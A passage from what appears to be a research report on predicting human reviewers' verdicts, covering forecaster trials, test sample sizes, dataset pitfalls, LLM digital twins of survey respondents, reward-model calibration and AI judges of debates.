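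The organisers recruited the 19 forecasters through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting. Their combined predictions did well, averaging −0.5 on a logarithmic score where 0 is perfect, roughly what a forecaster gets for putting 70% on something that then happens. A group of online crowdworkers scored about −4, roughly what a forecaster gets for putting 5% on something that happens. The comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers, who spent less effort and didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

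Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates also scored about −4, so in this case her fast judgments were a poor guide to her slow ones. The fast estimates may have been more overconfident than badly wrong, since one of the organisers' explanations for the forecasters' success is that the forecasters mostly added uncertainty.

A combined prediction cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* estimates that resources spent on the forecasters returned a little over 70% as much information as the same amount spent on her. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters provided nearly 90% as much information as her research did. Most of the value came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been more economical.

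This evidence is thin because it covers only eight claims and one evaluator. Forecasters had also predicted poorly in two smaller, earlier trials. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' notes before she reached her verdicts. The organisers had removed probabilities and general opinions from the notes, but the forecasters could still influence the verdicts they were predicting. Part 1 also illustrates why a predictor must do more than forecast the usual verdict. A crowd that always predicts that an investor will turn a start-up down may be right 99 times in 100 but miss the one investment that brings in most of the money.

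### What a convincing test costs

Organisers have to decide how much effort to put into checking predictions. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues that the evaluator's main job is to make sure the predictions are calibrated, so organisers can evaluate sparingly. They can cut back much less when the predictor has to meet a very low error rate.

Suppose the predictor marks some nodes as almost certain to be accepted, and developers count an error each time the reviewer objects to one of them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so developers need about 3/*p* cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to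 surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. The table applies this rule.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Reviewer-hours at 15 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 75 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 750 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.001% or more | 300,000 | 75,000 |

One full-time reviewer would take four or five months to do 750 hours of work and nearly four years to do 7,500. Developers who want the same assurance for each of ten types of node need ten times as many cases. The predictor must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A test that allows one error needs about 4,700 cases for the same assurance.

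All of this assumes that reviewers never give an answer they don't mean. If they do so 1% of the time, the predictor will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases, even if it is right about what every reviewer thinks. Taking the majority verdict of five reviewers on each case would remove nearly all the errors caused by independent slips, but the test would take 3,750 hours instead of 750.

Alternatively, the predictor could also forecast the slips and give such nodes a 99% chance of acceptance. Developers would then have to compare two rates, which takes more data than confirming that something never happens. Showing that the true objection rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the predicted 1% takes about 27,000 cases, even if reviewers object to exactly 1% of them.

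Faulty answers in tests of language models have already hidden some of the models' own errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined 15 tests on which models had stopped improving, partly because people blamed the remaining errors on the tests. About 5% of the questions they checked in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. But after they removed or corrected the faulty questions, most of the tests still had questions that leading models got wrong, though all or nearly all models should have found them easy.

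Vendrow and colleagues looked for faults by inspecting each question where at least one model disagreed with the recorded answer. They point out that this misses faults in questions where all the models agree with that answer. A developer who asks reviewers again only when they contradict the predictor would similarly miss reviewers' mistakes that match a wrong prediction, which would favour the predictor. The developer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the reviewers and the predictor agreed.

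The best way to divide a budget between nodes and reviewers depends on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses on each. Finding rare errors requires many different nodes, because extra verdicts on one node don't reveal errors in a type of node that nobody has tested.

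Using AI labels can provide more training data for the same budget. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that combines expert labels for part of a dataset with AI predictions for the rest, and keeps the overall labelling error small with high probability. AI labels are less suitable for testing, because a test for error rates of 0.1% needs labels that are wrong much less than 0.1% of the time.

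### How a dataset can mislead

A dataset can make a predictor look better or worse than it is in several ways, and each leaves signs that developers can look for:

- Reviewers may be inconsistent, which shows when they answer the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people preferred the same AI response three days later in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Annotators in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) marked errors twice, and their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some tasks do much better: in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that few annotation teams measure this at all.
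- Developers may test only on clear cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to test models, because slight ones were inconsistent. That reduces noise, but the resulting accuracy says little about close calls. The sign is a large gap between the number of verdicts collected and the number in the test.
- Reviewers may stop paying attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and annotators gave the same label in longer runs. Speed alone proves little, since they labelled the items they disagreed about no faster than the others. Questions with known answers, mixed in with the rest, are a more direct check.
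- Payment may reward the wrong behaviour. After a pilot with paid crowdworkers, Evans and colleagues switched to volunteers because they struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% every time and looking up the answers. Long runs of 50% would reveal the first problem, and implausibly accurate answers the second.
- Test questions may also appear in the training data, so that the predictor can rely on other people's answers to them. Its error will then rise on questions that nobody has answered before.
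- Reviewers may see the predictions, or the reasoning behind them, before they answer. Developers can measure the effect by hiding this material from a random half of the reviewers and comparing how often each half agrees with the predictor.

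## Building the predictor, and how well it does on surveys and experiments

Most software that predicts people's answers now starts from a large language model. Developers can describe a person in the prompt, give the model one person's interview or past answers, or train it further on many people's answers. Researchers have tested all three methods mainly on opinion surveys and psychology experiments, where human answers are plentiful. In these tests, models predict a group's average answer much better than they predict which members will differ from it, though the participants were not reviewing proofs or code.

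### Three ways to build it

The simplest method is to give the model a description of a person and ask how that person would respond. The developer writes a short profile, such as "a 52-year-old nurse with a college degree who usually votes Republican", and adds a question and the permitted answers. The developer can record a single answer or, with some models, the probability of each option. To predict a population's average, the developer repeats this with many profiles that match the population's mix of characteristics such as age and education. The method needs no data about real individuals and only a short prompt for each prediction. But two people with the same profile get the same prediction, so the method suits averages better than individuals.

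A digital twin needs a long record of one real person. The developer collects an interview or a set of answers, puts it into the prompt, and asks the model to answer a new question as that person would. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewed each participant for two hours, producing about 6,500 words per person. Twin-2K-500 uses survey answers instead. More than half the questions are about personality, and the rest cover cognitive ability, attitudes to money and risk, demographics, and whether the person would buy certain products at certain prices.

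Twins are useful when the developer wants to predict a particular reviewer's judgments. Building one takes hours of that person's time, and long prompts are expensive to run. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one of its surveys because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can save participants' time if suitable records already exist. Kinzinger and Hartmann built their twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years.

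The third method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The developer collects many examples, each containing a description of a situation, perhaps some facts about a person, and the answer that person gave. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the real answers, usually by minimizing the log loss described earlier. The developer then tests the model on people, questions or whole experiments that were not in the training data.

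Kinzinger and Hartmann describe two large examples of fine-tuning. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On experiments outside the training data, the models matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a larger model on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Fine-tuning requires computing power and a large, carefully prepared dataset, so it suits developers who already have many answers of the kind they want to predict. They could also combine fine-tuning with prompting, by fine-tuning on many reviewers' verdicts and then adding one reviewer's history to the prompt.

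### Predicting the average

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, was published in *Nature* in July 2026 and is a large test of the profile method. It uses an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. In such an experiment, one group might read a message that another doesn't, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The archive contains 469 of these effects.

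The researchers gave GPT-4 the material from each experiment and profiles of invented participants, listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different archive and reported a correlation of 0.85.

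GPT-4 cannot simply have memorised the results, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the time its training data ended. Correlations were lower on a second archive, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large studies that each test many interventions). Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4 there, so these results may be harder to predict.

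Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 also overestimated effects, predicting them to be about twice their real size. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that human forecasts showed the same pattern.

Predictions can correlate highly with actual effects and still be the wrong size, because correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, but the predictions are off by 2.5 points on average, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for every message. Halving the model's predictions would remove the error.

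Real predictions are less tidy, but a correction of this kind should still help if the exaggeration is stable. Developers need real results to find the right factor, and they have to check that it still holds when the material changes. A predictor of verdicts could have the same problem. It might rank nodes correctly by how likely reviewers are to object, but give objection rates that are all half or double the true ones. Operators could still use the ranking to decide which nodes to send to people, but a score function combines thousands of probabilities, so it needs the rates themselves to be accurate.

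Other studies of averages also had mixed results. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a test in which GPT-4 estimated the average answers to personality questions before 600 people answered them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions it had based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for questions it had based on an astrology textbook. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes, and an interaction occurs when that difference depends on something else, such as who the participant is. Interactions matter for a score function that gives careful reviewers more weight, because it has to predict which flaws bother those reviewers more than other people.

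Pew used a more expensive method to estimate averages. It built a twin for each of several thousand members of its survey panel, had the twins answer three surveys from early 2026, and compared the totals with the real ones. Its report is titled "Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really". Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions in one survey on which a model came within 5 percentage points of the real results on average. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both came that close on some questions, but each also did so on questions where the other didn't. Developers who rely on such a model therefore need to know which questions it handles well, and they can't assume that another model will do well on the same ones.

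### Predicting a particular person

Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the twins' accuracy divided by people's test-retest consistency. On the General Social Survey, twins with only demographic facts scored 0.74, about what a predictor would get by always choosing the most common answer. Twins with only an interview scored 0.83, and twins with both an interview and survey answers scored 0.86. (The same researchers' best simulation, discussed earlier, did somewhat better.) The ratio was 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games, in which participants make decisions about money.

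The twins in Twin-2K-500 did similarly well. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026) put the twins' accuracy at 71.7%, or about 88% of the participants' test-retest consistency. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked, such as people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

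Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on knowing anything about the person, as Peng and colleagues found when they tested twins from the same group of participants on 19 new studies. The table gives the average accuracy over 164 outcomes, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses.

| What the model received about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full record of survey answers | 0.748 |
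| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (Random answers, for comparison) | 0.629 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved its predictions by only 1.4 percentage points over those it made without knowing who the person was. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people. The correlation averaged 0.197 across outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

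A study of social-media users had a similar result. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports on a test of 27 models with 1,511 adults in Serbia, who each said how they would react to 56 posts. The models predicted the reactions with 70.7% accuracy on average. Always choosing the most common response would have scored about 79.3%, because most people didn't share or comment on most posts. The researchers then tested only whether the models could predict likes and dislikes, using a measure that gives no advantage to guessing the more common answer. The best models scored about 65.5%, where 50% is chance, so they had some ability to predict who would dislike which posts. Giving them fuller profiles of the participants barely helped.

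### Typical answers and individual departures

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined this problem across four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a statement 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it 75, the deviation is +15. A twin that answers 60 for everyone can look accurate because most deviations are small, even though it doesn't distinguish between people.

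Few researchers had checked for this. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that applied such simulations, and 35 of them tested only whether the simulation got the averages right. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but none of the six used the average answer as a baseline.

Ahn and colleagues found that this baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations, but the little information they contained was real. When the researchers gave each participant in the study by Peng and colleagues someone else's twin, the figure fell from 4.44% to no more than 0.036%.

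Much of the rest could have been noise, since people don't always repeat their answers. To check, Ahn and colleagues used questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They divided the variation in people's deviations into three parts. The table lists each part with an example of how it might appear among reviewers.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | How it might appear among reviewers |
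|---|---|---|
| The person's general tendency | 6.4% | Someone objects to more nodes of every kind than other reviewers do |
| The person's lasting response to this particular question | 54.8% | Someone reliably objects to a certain kind of step that others accept |
| Noise | 38.8% | Someone objects today and would accept the same node next month |

61.2% of the variation was stable and the twins accounted for only 5.3%, so noise alone doesn't explain their poor performance. They recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their lasting responses to particular questions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of those lasting responses.

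The more ambitious score functions need predictions of a reviewer's lasting response to a particular question. Knowing that a reviewer is strict in general isn't enough to predict which steps they would reject. If predictors of verdicts are as weak in this respect as the twins, operators could still estimate how a typical reviewer would respond, but they could not rely on predicted objections from especially careful ones. Verdicts may differ from survey answers here, because reviewers' skill at spotting a certain error may be easier or harder to predict than their taste in products.

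The baseline also had one advantage in this comparison, because it used other people's answers to the same question, which the language model did not receive. No such answers will exist for a node that nobody has reviewed, so a model that can estimate the typical answer is useful there. In Peng and colleagues' data, the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.774 across 133 questions. However, a developer who can show a node to a few reviewers may learn more from their average verdict than from an elaborate twin.

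### How many people the predictions could replace

A developer who wants to save reviewers' time needs to know how many human answers the predictions can replace. Wang and colleagues call this statistical substitutability, defined as how much a twin's predictions reduce the human measurement needed to draw valid conclusions about a chosen quantity, such as an average or the effect of a treatment.

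Researchers can combine the predictions with real answers from some of the people. They average the predictions for everyone, then correct that average by the average error among the people who answered. If the predictions for those people were 0.5 too high on average, for instance, they subtract 0.5. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to use predictions this way in experiments without biasing the estimated effect.

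The example below shows why it matters who gets which prediction. Four people rate a statement from 1 to 5. One set of predictions is fairly close to their ratings, and the other assigns the same numbers to the wrong people.

| Person | Real rating | Prediction | Prediction after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

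Both sets of predictions give the correct average and the same distribution of answers, so a test that compares only group results could not distinguish them. Now suppose the researcher can ask only Ana and Ben, whose ratings average 1.5. The original predictions for the two average 2, which is 0.5 too high. Subtracting 0.5 from the overall average prediction of 3 gives an estimate of 2.5, much closer than 1.5 to the true average of 3. The swapped predictions for the two average 4, which is 2.5 too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.5, worse than using the two ratings alone. Over all six pairs the researcher might have asked, the average error is 0.67 without predictions, 0.33 with the original ones and 1.00 with the swapped ones. More sophisticated methods give useless predictions little or no weight, which avoids most of the harm, but the researcher still needs as many human answers as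 without predictions.

A predictor can also reduce the amount of human data needed without resembling people. If every prediction were exactly one point too high, the predicted average would be wrong, but a single human answer would be enough to measure the error and correct every prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the need for human data.

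Predictions that have a correlation of *r* with people's answers can reduce the number of human answers needed by at most a fraction *r*², according to a standard result in statistics. Reaching that limit requires predictions for an unlimited number of people, weighted optimally. With the average correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found, a developer would at best need 961 people instead of 1,000, a reduction of about 4%. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.71.

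Wang and colleagues tested twins on 12 behavioural studies rebuilt from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers wondered whether this was because many tasks had no obvious connection to the information the twins had about the participants. So they added a study of what Americans believe supporters of the other party think, where a person's own party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some results there but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. Small samples of human answers often did not make the estimates more precise.

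Researchers have not agreed on what evidence would justify using simulated people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls one common approach heuristic. In this approach, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in a related setting, then treat the two as interchangeable. Researchers who did this with a predictor of verdicts would test it on human-written arguments and then trust it on AI-written ones. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a mistake even if the predictor's averages were right for both kinds of argument.

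### Where better records, models and training helped

More information about a person helps in some settings. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared 60 ways of building twins of 500 members of the German panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Accuracy rose with the amount of information, but adding the least informative quarter of the questions helped only a little. Giving the model the original questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary of the person. The best twins reached 78.8% accuracy, and the best correlation across people was 0.590.

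That correlation is three times the one Peng and colleagues found, and at best it would reduce the number of human answers needed by about 35%. The questions may explain much of the difference. The panel's questions cover work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and one answer on these subjects often limits what the others can be. Someone who reports being retired is unlikely to report a long commute. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that had less to do with the recorded answers.

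The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that digital twins predicted answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well from the most relevant part of a person's record as from all of it. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies people support, the model recovered a part of their lasting responses that accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations. The recovered part accounted for only 0.4% on the 29 questions outside the policy task, though people's responses to those were almost as stable.

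Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, automated the selection of relevant information for predicting whether people would buy a product at a given price. A language model proposed traits that might affect the decision and looked for evidence of them in each person's earlier answers. The system kept only the two traits that improved predictions on a small training set, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. The evidence for both came from just seven survey questions. On new people and new products, replacing each person's full survey record with this evidence and a rule for using it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount when the researchers used the participants' answers from a later survey. Larger models that read the full record did not consistently improve accuracy. Even the improved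 accuracy was far below the 85% rate at which participants repeated their own decisions.

The same approach might suit predictors of verdicts. The developer could supply a short record of how a reviewer handled similar steps, such as inductions or loops with unusual stopping conditions, instead of the reviewer's life story. The evidence for using people's general writing is weaker. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models answer a personality questionnaire as particular people, based on those people's social-media posts. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models often did badly on people with very high or very low scores. GPT-4 did much better when given people's personality scores directly, which suggests that it could use clear information about a trait but had trouble inferring the trait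 from posts.

Newer models are not clearly better at predicting individuals. Zhang and Ma tested six models on Twin-2K-500 and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, the best barely above the original 71.7%. In Peng and colleagues' data, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted people's deviations less well than the older GPT-4.1. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But more capable models may also give the right answer where people give a wrong one, as with the exam questions.

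Zhang and Ma found many cases of this. In one classic experiment, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimate toward it. Three of the models almost always gave the correct answer of 54, whatever number they saw. In another task, the best strategy is to always choose the more likely option. Every model did this, but only 30% of people did. In a hypothetical scenario, about 45% of people refused a vaccine, while the twins refused it less than 10% of the time in five of the models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known biases, and the other models reproduced between five and seven.

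If a predictor expects reviewers to be more rational than they are, its operators can end up trusting the AI's judgment again instead of the reviewers'. For example, most reviewers would approve the step that divides by zero. If the predictor assumes that they will notice the error, it will wrongly forecast objections. The step will get the low score it deserves, but that score will reflect the AI's judgment of the step. If that judgment were wrong, the forecast would be wrong for the same reason.

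Fine-tuning improves predictions about groups more clearly than predictions about individuals. The models of Kolluri and colleagues improved the predicted distribution of answers in new experiments. Yet Ahn and colleagues found that predictions from the same project accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in individual deviations, the lowest figure in their four datasets. They also compared two other fine-tuned models with their original versions. Fine-tuning raised the spread of one model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But both models became worse at predicting individuals' lasting responses to particular questions, and one lost almost all of that ability.

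Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data and also did well on new tasks. One objection is that its data record each experiment trial by trial, so a model can use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Somebody who has picked the left-hand option ten times will probably pick it again, and a model can learn to predict this without using any information about the task. Centaur's success on new tasks only partly answers this objection, because people repeat themselves in new tasks too. A reviewer who gives one verdict on each node provides fewer such habits to exploit, so Centaur's results may overstate how well the method would predict verdicts.

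Binz and colleagues later produced Psych-201, a test of how closely language models match human behaviour. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, it shows that post-training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, systematically makes models behave less like people. Giving a chat model a person to imitate did not improve its individual predictions on this test. Developers may therefore get a better predictor by fine-tuning the raw model instead of the chat model.

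### How overconfident the predictions are

Most of these studies don't measure overconfidence, because they record one answer from each twin and not the probability the model gave it. If a twin answers "agree", the model might have given that answer a probability of 55% or 99%. The most direct evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who did obtain probabilities and, as described earlier, found very little miscalibration. That result is encouraging, but survey answers are rarely predictable enough to test whether a model can distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

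The spread of the twins' answers provides indirect evidence. Ahn and colleagues found that twins' answers to a question varied less than people's in three of the four datasets, and Peng and colleagues found the same in 154 of 164 outcomes. A developer who estimates how many reviewers would object to a node by counting objections among their twins could therefore miss rare objections. Suppose 1% of careful reviewers would spot a subtle flaw. If every twin gives the typical verdict, none will object, and the node will look as safe as one with no flaw.

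Yet the twins' answers vary too much to be good predictions of individuals. A forecaster who knows little about how people differ should keep each prediction close to the average. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions, divided by the spread of the human answers, equals the correlation between predicted and real deviations from the average. The table compares this ideal with the spread that Ahn and colleagues measured. The last column is the square root of the column for variation explained, and is only a rough guide because the measured spread is a median over questions.

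| Dataset | Variation in deviations explained | Twins' spread, relative to people's | Best spread for predicting individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies by Peng and colleagues | 4.4% | 0.63 | about 0.21 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 0.58 | about 0.23 |
| Experiments collected by Kolluri and colleagues | 1.8% | 0.49 | about 0.14 |
| 2016 American election survey | 10.8% | 0.99 | about 0.33 |

In each dataset, the twins' answers differ from one another two and a half to four times as much as the information in them justifies. The model is overconfident in that it treats weak clues about a person as strong ones. This helps explain why giving everybody the average answer predicted better than the twins did. Shrinking the differences between the twins would improve their predictions of individuals, much as halving GPT-4's predicted effects would improve its predictions of experiments. But it would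 make the twins' answers even more uniform, and so worse for estimating how many people hold an unusual view.

A predictor that outputs probabilities can avoid this conflict because it doesn't have to give a single answer. For a reviewer it has little information about, it can assign 99% to acceptance and 1% to an objection. These probabilities are calibrated if 1% of such reviewers object, even though the predictor can't identify which ones will.

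## Predicting verdicts on arguments and on code

Unlike an answer to a survey question about opinions, a verdict on a proof step or a program can be mistaken. Software that predicts verdicts therefore has to forecast when reviewers will make errors, which is harder than forecasting what they like. Researchers have tested such software on evaluations including ratings of AI output, judgments on debates, court votes and decisions about code. The predictions usually beat chance but often barely beat a simple baseline, and they are far less reliable than a long argument network would require.

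### Reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and training gives the model a way to assign every response a score. Developers usually turn the scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*)))

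Suppose A scores 2.0, B scores 0.9 and C scores −0.2. A leads B by 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of being preferred to B, or odds of 3 to 1. B also leads C by 1.1, so its odds of being preferred to C are also 3 to 1. A leads C by 2.2, so its odds are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, a 90% chance. Training adjusts the model to lower the log loss on people's real choices.

The formula limits what the model can predict. Each response has only one score, so the forecast is the same for every person. A 75% forecast could mean that everybody finds the choice fairly close, or that three-quarters of people always want one kind of answer and the rest always want another. The forecast also depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would change no prediction, so the scores don't show whether people would find any of the responses acceptable. To predict verdicts on nodes this way,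 developers would need a fixed point of comparison, such as a step that reviewers consider just rigorous enough, and would predict whether reviewers prefer a new step to that one.

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked two reward models against people's votes. One was trained on more than five million human preferences and belongs to Arena, which runs a website where people compare AI responses. The other is a smaller public model. The table shows how often each model picked the response that the person preferred, excluding ties. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

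| Subject | Comparisons | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other specialist subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The high figure for mathematics fits the hope that people's verdicts are more regular where terms are precise, although the mathematical comparisons may have been more one-sided. Predictions were no more accurate for coding than for everyday requests. Some of the errors must come from the voters, since people in the small study described earlier repeated their own preferences only 68% of the time after three days.

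Calibration varies more than accuracy. It is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports this error for models tested on RewardBench, a set of test questions for reward models. An ordinary language model was right 69.6% of the time, with a calibration error of 26.7 percentage points. After the researchers' training, accuracy rose to 90.9% and the error fell to 5.2 points. GPT-4o helped verify the labels, so the result measures agreement with a checked answer key more than with any particular person.

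Replacing people with AI labels in this way can make a predictor look better calibrated to human judgment than it is. Li, Huang and colleagues found calibration errors of only 1 to 3 points for their statistical model of comparisons, but it was reproducing the reward model's probabilities, not human votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict how preferences divide, such as 70% for one response and 30% for the other. Few datasets have enough ratings of each item to show that division, so the researchers used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to supply the preferences. The method might work equally well on human answers, but someone would still have to collect them.

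Two other ideas from this research suit a predictor that must avoid overconfidence. *WildReward* (2026) measures confidence by the gap between two scores and applies a threshold to it, like the one described earlier for abstention. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies models that put a lower and an upper bound on each probability, and penalises lower bounds that are too high. A score function could use the lower bound on the probability that reviewers accept a node, so that uncertainty about the reviewers would lower the network's score. If the predictor gave a range of 97% to 99.9%, the function would use 97%.

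### Judging debates

Arguments are closer to what Barstad has in mind, and debate experiments are a useful source because people and AI models have judged the same kind of material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by people without expertise in the subjects. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one side, and picked again.

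In the main debate condition, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The results for AI judges were mixed:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
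| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models had little room to improve because they could already give the correct answers. Because they were more accurate than the participants, they are poor stand-ins for them. If GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% of a set of debates correctly and a group of people judged 57.6% of the same debates correctly, their verdicts could match in at most 67.2% of the debates, and only if GPT-5.2 was right every time the people were.

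About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, so the researchers also tried to give the models similar starting beliefs by putting either the true or the false belief in their instructions. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy before the debate to 52.3%, much closer to the human figure, but its accuracy after the debate was almost the same, at 50.8%. Copies given the true belief improved slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those given the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions had made the model less responsive to the debate than the participants were as a group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more like people, with significant gains of about 7 and 10 percentage points. But Carro and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement with individuals, so even for these two models, similar averages don't show that the model changed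 its verdict on the same debates as a person would.

Their results suggest that counting only the verdicts reviewers give with high confidence would raise accuracy but leave out most verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. When they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which they did for 27.6% of verdicts, they were right 75.0% of the time.

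### When the imitation is more accurate than the person

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts with those of individual people. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. After questioning two AI debaters, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. Across 448 debates, they were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o did about as well, at 69.8%. When the researchers gave it profiles of the participants, with details such as age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

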